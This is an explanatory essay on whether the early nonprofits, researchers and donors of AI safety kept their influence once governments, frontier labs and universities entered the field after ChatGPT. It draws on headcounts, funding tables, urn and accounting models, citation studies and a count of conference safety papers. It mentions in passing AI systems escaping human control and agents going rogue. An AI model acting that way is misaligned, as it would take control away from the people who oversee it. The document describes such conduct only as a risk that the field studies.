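# Mainstream entry into AI safety and the lasting influence of the field's early builders

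## What is being asked, and who came early and late?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. One branch deals with catastrophic risk, the possibility that highly capable systems escape human control or give more people the means of mass killing, with consequences up to human extinction. For about two decades this branch consisted of a few small nonprofits, researchers and donors. Since late 2022, governments, university departments and some of the world's most valuable companies have entered it.

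When institutions many times larger enter a field, does the influence of those who invested in it early persist? The question matters most to people deciding where to put money and careers. Anyone who funds research ten years before it is widely wanted is betting that the work will still shape the field after larger institutions arrive. The bet can fail because the newcomers ignore the early work and follow their own priorities. It can also fail if they adopt the early ideas wholesale but would have reached much the same ideas unaided, because the early money then achieved little even though the influence was real.

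### Terms

The early movers are the people, nonprofits and funders who worked on catastrophic AI risk before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and interest surged. The later entrants are the governments, university departments and companies that took up the subject at scale afterwards. Mainstreaming is the subject's move from a small, dedicated community into large, general institutions.

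Much of the early movers' work was field-building, which means spending to enlarge or improve a field rather than to produce research directly. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts fellowships, courses, university groups, shared offices, conferences and grantmaking as field-building. The work is attractive because an hour spent training someone can yield many hours of that person's work.

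A group's relative influence is the share of a field's effort that it carries out or directs, and its absolute influence is the total amount. One can fall while the other rises. Suppose a foundation pays 40 of the 50 people in a young field, and ten years later it pays 200 of 2,000. Its relative influence has dropped from 80% to 10%, but its absolute influence has grown fivefold. Someone who looks at only one measure will miss either the foundation's decline relative to the field or the growth in the work it supports.

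Neither number is enough to determine what the foundation achieved. Counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the early investment. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a team of seven. It has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. Many of them were already on their way there. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join, then roughly 90 of the 1,000 would not be in the field without BlueDot, which is how 80,000 Hours arrives at "nearly 100 careers". But the 10% is an assumption, and the estimate would be about ten careers at 1% and more than 300 at 50%.

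Payrolls don't show another kind of influence. Suppose 600 of the 1,800 people whom the imaginary foundation does not pay work on problems that its first 40 researchers defined. This is course-setting, meaning early work that fixes the direction of later and larger efforts, and much of the case for investing early depends on it.

### Who came when

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest institution in this history, the Singularity Institute for AI, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system more capable than people at any cognitive task. MIRI turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might do enormous harm, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the field's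 donors and institutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in the same year, though Campos and Schiff give 2003. A small circle of private donors paid for most of the early work. DeepMind, the first company with the stated mission of building AGI, was founded in 2010. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AGI's dangers to a wide readership.

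Larger sums followed between 2015 and 2017. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which used it for a research grants programme. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. But 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on catastrophic AI risk in 2017.

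ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Within a year the British and American governments had each announced an AI safety institute, both around the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both governments have since renamed their institutes and changed their mandates. FHI, one of the field's two founding institutions, closed in April 2024, before much of the field's success.

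By late 2026 the subject had reached the cabinet and the stock market. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech on 12 October that the prime minister had given him a seat in cabinet because the country takes AI seriously. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also promised Britain's renamed AI Security Institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. On 19 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system's behaviour match human values and intent). He also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

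According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic had already let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an early AI safety nonprofit founded in 2021. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move technical employees onto safety work, and puts the company's market value at about $1.3 trillion.

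### How many people, how much money

The most detailed public headcount of the field adds up estimates for each organisation. It gives a total equivalent to about 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance or advocacy. The September 2025 update gives about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Its compiler searched for organisations using ordinary web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. The 2025 lists contain 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones.

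Technical staff numbers began to climb steeply around 2020, two years before ChatGPT, while growth on the policy side sped up around 2023. Research was therefore already expanding before the later entrants arrived, so the surge of public interest cannot have started that expansion, though it may well have sustained it.

The count almost certainly understates how many people work on AI safety, because it starts from organisations that are labelled as working on it. It leaves out someone in a computer science department who splits the week between benchmarking language models and inventing ways to align them. It also omits some academics who work only on AI safety but belong to no safety organisation, and it includes few Chinese institutes. A member of the Berkeley center objected that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted.

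There are errors in the other direction too. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is entered at 25, though a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to transformative AI, and one research nonprofit, Apart Research, appears twice. BlueDot's figure of nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety jobs is another reason for caution. If both figures used the same definition of a safety job, almost the whole field would have taken the same course. It seems much more likely that the definitions differ.

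No comparable total exists for universities. Safety papers now appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences, but papers do not convert neatly into people.

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of full-time safety staff at frontier labs, the large companies that train the most capable general models. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded that all these staff might fit on one transatlantic flight and likened the investment in such roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives the number as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of the 373 and xAI for two or three. Mentat points out that it is unclear what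 qualifies as safety work, and none of the four companies appears to publish its own count of safety staff.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes compute allocation among three things the company has begun to report. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources go to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Monitoring means watching systems that are already running, so the percentage doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

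Philanthropic funding is better documented. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its total giving across all causes rose by more than half that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts them on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

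In the public sector, the AI Security Institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of state computing facilities. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls it "the world's largest and best-funded team" dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks, though OpenAI's safety staff may be larger, at about 200 people by Olson's estimate. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund with outside partners. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced its first 60 projects.

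In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for the institute and £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million to the initiative in credits for using their models. The Budget confirmed those sums. It also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

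| Body | People working on safety | Money | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations labelled "AI safety", worldwide | about 400 (2022); about 1,100 (2025) | no total | organisation-by-organisation count |
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety, security, field-building) | funds others' staff | $168m (2024); $351m (2025); over $1bn expected (2026) | Coefficient Giving |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100+ technical staff | £66m a year; a further £120m announced October 2026 | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
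| Alignment Project | 60 funded projects | £27m in total | AI Security Institute |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | no figure | £165m | HM Treasury |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | no figure | £40m | Professional Security |
| EU AI Office | about 50 (outside estimate) | no comparable figure | organisation-by-organisation count |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | about 10 (outside estimate) | no comparable figure | organisation-by-organisation count |
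| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | about 373 of 11,000+ (outside estimate) | no published safety budget | Mentat, after Olson |

The British institute's regular budget is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving, the early movers' main backer, expects to commit in 2026. The gap is partly an artefact, since Coefficient Giving's total includes grants that pay out over two or three years, and the institute's figure leaves out the government computers it uses. Still, governments are far larger than Coefficient Giving but do not yet spend more on AI safety, at least through the British institute, which regards itself as the best funded of its kind. Only the frontier labs have resources on another scale, and they do not disclose how much goes to safety.

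Staff numbers depend more on who is counting. In the 2025 lists, the labs and British, American and European government bodies account for about 245 of some 1,109 people, or 22%. But those lists include only 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100, and 105 people in total at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where Olson finds several times as many. Using the higher numbers raises the combined share of labs and governments to roughly 40%. This estimate is crude because it mixes dates and definitions, but it shows how much an answer about relative influence depends on the choice of list.

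### Shaped or swamped

People who think the early movers set the field's direction usually point first to their ideas. Campos and Schiff credit MIRI and FHI with most of the early influential articles and with the field's core concepts. Researchers still use terms that the two institutes promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off), and newcomers who adopt a field's terms often adopt its list of problems too. Campos and Schiff also see the institutes' influence in policy, including the creation of the US government's AI safety institute.

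Defenders of field-building also point to its influence on people's careers. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in how they chose their path, according to 80,000 Hours. However, the survey covered only people who had joined the field, and Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder. The survey is decent evidence that the projects influenced many careers, but weaker evidence of how many of those careers would not have happened without them.

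People who think the early movers were swamped look at who holds power inside the larger institutions. In August 2024, after a run of departures from OpenAI, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized" there. He had left unhappy with the company's direction, so he was not neutral, but he had seen it from the inside. A broader version of the worry is that it scarcely matters who leads the safety field, because the AI industry is outgrowing it. 80,000 Hours, which has every reason to think well of field-building, concedes that the industry is growing faster than AI safety in both funding and staff. On this view, the early movers could keep all their influence over safety research and still lose influence over AI.

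Fortune reported in the same article that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known figures in machine learning, thought the safety community's focus on threats to humanity was overhyped. A university or ministry that takes up "AI safety" may mean something much closer to these researchers' concerns than to Bostrom's.

Campos and Schiff report the familiar criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they trace partly to the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. They also note the related criticism that few people at MIRI or FHI had a technical background in AI. Whatever its merits, the monoculture charge applies only if the early culture still strongly influences the field, so it fits poorly with the idea that the early movers were swamped.

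The two positions are partly compatible, because an idea can spread while the people who had it lose influence. Their supporters disagree about which evidence is decisive. Citations and shared terminology favour the early movers almost by default, just as budgets and org charts count against them. A stricter test is whether the later entrants make sacrifices, such as delaying a product or funding unglamorous research, that they would not have made without the early movers.

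Sorting everyone into early and late is difficult because early movers helped found or staff several of the later institutions. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. OpenAI took $30 million from the field's main philanthropic funder. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, though the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chair is a technology investor.

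Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. A group that had left OpenAI, including several safety researchers, founded it in 2021, so it is an early mover by both date and conviction. It is also a trillion-dollar listed company. Counting it as early makes the early movers' relative influence look enormous, while counting it as late makes them look like a small charity sector beside a giant industry.

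Individual careers can also span more than one category. Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at DeepMind before ChatGPT existed. The AI Security Institute's website lists him as its chief scientist, and Coefficient Giving names him as the leader of Resolution, the recipient of its $160 million. A headcount at each stage would have put him in a different category, though he worked on much the same subject throughout.

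## What makes early influence last or fade as a field grows?

Unlike Irving, most people who join a growing field have no history in it. Early influence lasts only if some of these newcomers continue work that others began, and some kinds of early work depend on this far more than others.

### Reasons to work early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters does the most good. He weighed one reason to wait against four reasons to start early.

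The reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to deal with it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She could have directed the same effort better if she had waited until closer to the time.

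Course-setting, by contrast, favors acting early, because a change of direction is worth more the sooner it comes. Ord was thinking mainly of a movement correcting itself. In his example, effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, train specialists in one risk when they need generalists. Setting a course for governments and companies is more ambitious, since they have no obligation to listen.

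Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean lasting gains in ability that take little effort to maintain, such as a degree, better management or political influence. Growth means spending labour now to have more of it later. Invested money might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. An hour of early recruiting might yield a hundred hours, though recruitment levels off once a movement has reached the people most naturally drawn to it. Work has serial depth when its stages must follow one another, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this last reason. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

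Self-improvement depends least on later entrants. A researcher who has learned to run good experiments keeps the skill whatever newcomers decide to study, and invested money doesn't depend on them either. Recruitment is less secure, because a recruit adds to the early movers' effort only while sharing their aims. Serial depth requires someone to build on the earlier work, and newcomers who start a separate line of research get no use from it. Setting the course of a whole field depends entirely on others following it.

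Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. These guesses relied partly on the forecasts of the day. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. If human-level AI is closer, there is less reason to wait for better information and less time for recruitment to compound.

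He made an exception for early research that gives a subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream academics. But he also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's core values. These points are in tension because academics drawn by a subject's respectability are less likely to share its founders' values than people the founders recruited themselves.

In 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum promoted Ord's essay, which the forum had copied from the Global Priorities Project, and asked readers whether the movement had divided its resources correctly since its publication. One commenter thought the movement still had too little talent and power and had repeatedly drained its best sources of growth. That is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that the movement struggled to follow Ord's advice to build capacity first, even if it accepted that advice.

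The people who first set a field's direction do so when they are least able to foresee what the field will need. If newcomers later abandon that direction, they may be wasting a good start or correcting a bad one, and measuring the early builders' influence doesn't show which.

### Copying and dilution

A simple urn model shows how an early lead can survive growth. The urn starts with eight red balls and two blue ones. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the urn holds R red balls out of N, the chance of adding a red one is R/N. The expected number of red balls after the draw is R + R/N out of N + 1, which is still a share of R/N. The expected red share therefore stays at 80% however many balls are added. Sociologists and historians of science use the term cumulative advantage for this kind of process, in which whatever is already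 common attracts most of the additions.

The 80% is an average over many urns. In any single urn, the share drifts at first and then settles, typically within about 12 percentage points of where it began. It moves most in the first few draws, because one extra ball changes the share more when the urn holds ten balls than when it holds a thousand. For the same reason, an urn that starts with 80 red balls out of 100 typically settles closer to its starting share, within about four points of 80%.

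If 90 balls from outside now join the original ten, and nine of the 90 are red, the urn holds 17 red balls out of 100, so the red share falls from 80% to 17%. If copying then resumes, the expected share stays at 17%, because copying preserves the current proportion on average and does not restore the earlier one.

Early builders keep their share of influence when newcomers take up existing problems, as a doctoral student does when working on a supervisor's problem. That share shrinks when newcomers bring their own agenda, such as a laboratory that arrives with its own research programme and perhaps a new label for it.

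It also matters how much the urn has grown before the outside balls go in. Suppose copying had already filled it to 100 balls, with the expected 80 of them red, before the 90 outside balls were added. Then 89 of the 190 balls would be red, or 47%, compared with 17% for an urn that had not grown first. This is a reason, not given in Ord's essay, to recruit before the outsiders come.

### Share and amount

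A small accounting model separates what the early movers do themselves from what others do at their direction. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let s be the early movers' own share of a field's effort, and let p be the fraction of the entrants' effort that follows the early movers' direction. Then:

influence = s + p(1 − s)

Suppose the early movers supply 100 units of effort, which is the whole field at first, and entrants then add 1,900. The early movers' own share, s, falls to 100 out of 2,000, or 0.05. If p is 0.2, their influence is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.24. The influenced share has fallen from 100% to 24%, but influenced effort has risen from 100 to 480 units. Of those, 380 come from people the early movers neither employ nor fund.

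| Fraction of entrants' effort that follows (p) | Influenced share of the field | Influenced effort (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 195 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 480 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 1,050 |

As entrants multiply, s shrinks towards zero and influence approaches p, so the early movers' own effort hardly affects their influence. In the example, they could gain another 100 units by doubling their own effort or by persuading entrants to redirect about 5% of theirs. Which is easier depends on how open the entrants are to persuasion.

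The early movers' absolute influence can also fall, which the formula doesn't show because it holds their own effort at 100 units. Suppose entrants hire away the people behind 60 of those units and put them on other work, while only 2% of the entrants' original 1,900 units follows the early direction. Influenced effort then falls from 100 units to 40 + 38, or 78.

The model is also crude in treating following as all or nothing, since a newcomer may adopt a problem but reject the accepted way of solving it. It also counts entrants towards p even if they would have chosen the same problem unprompted, so the formula needs a correction before it can be used to assess counterfactual value.

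Whether 480 units out of 2,000 is better than 100 out of 100 depends on how the value of work changes as a field grows. If returns are linear, each unit is worth the same in a large field as in a small one, so only the absolute amount matters, and the early movers' influence has become almost five times as valuable.

Suppose instead that each doubling of total effort does the same amount of good, so going from 100 to 200 units is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Removing a stake of x units from a total of T then loses log₂(T) − log₂(T − x) doublings. For a small stake this is about 1.44 × x/T, so the stake's value is roughly proportional to its share of the total. If a funder directs 10 of the first 100 units and later 48 of the 2,000, the stake grows nearly fivefold, but its value falls by more than three quarters, from 0.15 of a doubling to 0.035.

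Real research probably lies between these cases. Returns diminish when people take the best problems first or duplicate one another's work, and Ord mentions that they diminish when many people work side by side. Returns stay closer to linear when a field has plenty of separate problems of similar value. Share matters for a different reason when only one version can win, as when a government adopts a single official safety test, because doubling the number of people on a losing proposal may achieve nothing.

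### The first papers in a field

Citations provide a lot of evidence on whether early work stays influential. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008), the physicist Mark Newman began with a model by Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science. The model works much like drawing from the urn: each new paper cites earlier papers with a probability proportional to the citations they already have plus a constant r, which gives uncited papers a chance.

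Newman derived a formula for the expected number of citations to a paper based on its place in the order of publication. If t runs from 0 for a field's first paper to 1 for its latest, the expected number is r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1), where α describes how quickly highly cited papers become rare. He tested this on research into the theory of networks, a subject that physicists had largely ignored until the late 1990s. His sample contained 2,407 papers from June 1998 to June 2008, and the best fit was r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With those values, the expected number of citations is about 227 for a paper one hundredth of the way through the sequence, about 32 for a paper one tenth of the way through, and fewer than five for a paper at the midpoint.

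The data came fairly close. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, and the second tenth, published only a little later, averaged 26. The latest tenth averaged 0.08, partly because there had been little time to cite them. Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, showed a similar early advantage over 24 years.

Early papers on adult neural stem cells did not have this advantage. They had more citations than later ones, but only in proportion to their age. Newman attributes this to the papers never forming a field of their own, since they belonged to a larger literature on neural stem cells that already had its own standard references. Early AI safety papers could also lack the advantage if later entrants treat the subject as a branch of machine learning, where there are already plenty of other papers to cite. If AI safety is a separate field, its first papers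 should stay prominent as it grows.

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) examines a related model by the economist Herbert Simon, in which each addition either copies something that exists or, with probability ρ, starts something new. In this model, the first entrant should be 1/ρ times the size that the general pattern implies. That is ten times if one addition in ten is new, and twice if half are. The study compared the founding paper on scale-free networks, in which a few points hold most of the links, with 692 later papers on the subject. The founding paper had 9.78 times the citations that the fitted line implied, against a predicted factor of about 9.5. But it is also among the five papers from which Newman built his sample, so the two results are not independent.

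*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of physics papers, one led by a man and the other by a woman. The earlier paper tended to receive more citations, whether a man or a woman had led it.

All this evidence probably overstates how reliably an early start leads to lasting influence. Newman began with five papers he already knew were well cited, so his study misses would-be founders whom nobody followed. Even in his sample, some early papers gained little from being early, and some late ones did far better than the model predicts. One paper from 2006 had only 63 citations but was further above the average for its date than the most cited paper, which had 2,623.

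A citation is also weak evidence that a founding paper shaped the direction of later work. Researchers often cite a founding paper in their first paragraph out of courtesy or habit, even when their work doesn't draw on it.

### When a leading scientist dies

A better test of direction would remove an influential person from a field and see who takes over. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) approximates this test by studying what happens after such people die. The title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

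Azoulay and colleagues studied 12,935 elite life scientists ("stars") in the United States and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Software grouped papers into narrow subfields by their keywords, titles and abstracts. It ignored citations and co-authorship because using them would have built the star's influence into the definition of the subfield. The researchers compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive, matching them on the journal and year of the star's paper, its citations, its number of authors and the star's age. Before the deaths, output in the two groups had followed similar paths.

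After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. That rise kept growing and fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years. Most of the new authors had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations increased by about 38%, while the number of weak papers did not increase.

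These outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some of its work did not rise. In the accounting model, their p would be high for problems and low for methods. The number of outsiders' papers citing the dead star also rose, by about 8%, compared with 16% for papers that didn't cite the star. A leader's citations can therefore keep growing while the subfield moves away from the leader's approach.

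Very few of the stars could have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, and by about 4% after the death of one with a weaker record, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

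A star's influence could also last after their death. Outsiders entered less readily where the subfield was tightly knit, or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large part of the funding. Among the subfields of the most eminent stars, for example, outsiders' output rose by about 22% in the less coherent ones and 7% in the more coherent ones. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because many of the differences were not statistically significant and deaths were not random within each group.

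It is unclear whether the newcomers made science better off. They did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They dropped this judgement from the published article, where they allow that gatekeeping may help a young field, whose members need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's results.

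The comparison with AI safety is loose. The biologists' subfields were small and mature, and outsiders came in after a leader had gone. Newcomers to AI safety arrived in large numbers while most of the early leaders were still working, so they might have deferred to those leaders more, or been too numerous for deference to matter. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to keep control more easily where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. In frontier AI that equipment is mostly computing hardware, and the companies that own it decide who may use it. On this reasoning, insiders at those companies have the advantage, whether or not they entered the field early.

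### The marks of a founding period

A field's early directions can persist in its organisations as well as in its papers and people. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted 2000) that organisations keep traits from the society in which they were founded, which later scholars call imprinting. By "social structure" he meant stable features of the world outside the organisation, including laws, institutions and population. His theory is therefore more about the conditions at the time of founding than about what the founders wanted.

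Some kinds of organisation become possible only when a society has the means to run them, and founders then create many at about the same time. Stinchcombe's example in *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), a reissued version of the argument, is the urban building trade. Its separate crafts, specialist subcontractors and contracts with customers took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. They depended on dense settlement, enforceable contracts and workers who could move between employers. The arrangement has persisted since then, partly because it suits building work and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

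The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management's *Imprinting* reports considerable historical evidence that organisations from the same period and region are unusually alike. This fits imprinting theory but doesn't settle the cause, since organisations of the same age may be alike because they still face similar conditions, or because those that were different have closed. Survival is a problem for the theory either way, because many new kinds of organisation fail early. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* explains that Stinchcombe also described this problem, which he called the "liability of newness".

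Founders may matter more than he allowed. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, starts from the observation that entrepreneurs can shape the organisations they found for a long time, despite great changes around them. He used archives to follow the German optics firm Carl Zeiss from 1846 to 1990, through two world wars and the division of Germany. Zeiss is a remarkable example of persistence, but a single long-lived company can't show how often founders have such lasting influence. A founding value may also stay in place while what people do in its name changes.

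If imprinting is real, early movers can best influence a later institution when it is being created and its first staff are choosing its tasks and procedures. They would find it harder to influence a university department or ministry that took up AI safety decades after its founding, because it would already have its own ways of hiring people and judging work. Even a new institute takes much of its form from the government or company that creates it, so early movers who help found one compete with that government or company for influence.

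## Whose questions does academic AI safety research now pursue?

University computer science departments had their own conferences, reviewers and favourite problems long before AI safety reached them. If Stinchcombe was right that institutions keep the habits they were founded with, safety research in these departments should resemble the rest of machine learning more than it resembles the early nonprofits. Conference papers can be used to check this, because computer scientists present most of their serious work at conferences, and a paper at a leading conference counts for about as much as a journal article does in biology.

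### The conference count

A BlueDot-funded research project, which reported its results in 2026, classified the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put it into one of four classes: safety, which covered work on frontier models and misaligned behaviour; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Each safety paper then got one of 17 topic labels.

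The researchers drew up a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for those names in the opening pages and acknowledgments of each safety paper to find out who had produced or supported it. A language model checked every match so that a passing mention of OpenAI, for example, would not count as a link to it.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
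|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of accepted papers has grown about 25-fold since 2019, but that estimate depends heavily on the 2019 count of just nine papers. If the model had found twelve, the growth would have been 19-fold, and if it had found six, 38-fold. The rise from 1% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026 is much more reliable. Nine in ten of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later, so nearly all of this literature appeared after ChatGPT's release.

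Most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had one, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable comparison, so it is better to compare 2026 with all the earlier years combined. Over the whole period, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link. Without 2026, the figure was roughly 450 of 1,330, or a third, about twice the 2026 share.

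The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure only to 17% or 18%. Gaps in the list could matter more, because omitting organisations that opened recently would exaggerate the latest fall. The list also includes companies and Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal, so it isn't limited to early movers. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. If only the organisation that led each paper is counted, MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, ranks first with 48 papers. Mila follows with 46, though the researchers admit they credited it more generously than the companies.

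Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in ten and eight. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for about 5% of the safety papers at these conferences. The true share is probably higher, since staff at organisations that depend on its grants may not acknowledge it in every paper.

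Between 2019 and 2026, linked papers rose from five to 150 a year, and unlinked papers from four to 804. In the accounting model, the early movers' share is shrinking even though their output is growing, and their influence increasingly depends on what the unlinked papers are about.

### Four lines of research

The two largest topics are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Adversarial robustness has 298 and scalable oversight has 164, and each of these four topics has a different origin.

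Learning from human feedback, the core of alignment training, trains a model on people's judgements of its output, so programmers do not have to specify exactly what they want. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Computer scientists had experimented with human ratings as a training signal for years, but the version now in use goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its lead author, Paul Christiano, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg.

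*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats the 2017 paper as one of four canonical works on aligning AI with human values, each with more than 1,000 citations. OpenAI or Anthropic researchers led the other three. The selection relied on both citations and expert judgement, so someone else might have added *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper in which Stanford researchers showed how to do without the second model. Universities have taken up the question, but they don't simply apply the labs' answer.

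Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, or can't check at all. The name comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Christiano. At OpenAI in 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one approach, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a flaw is easier to recognise than to find.

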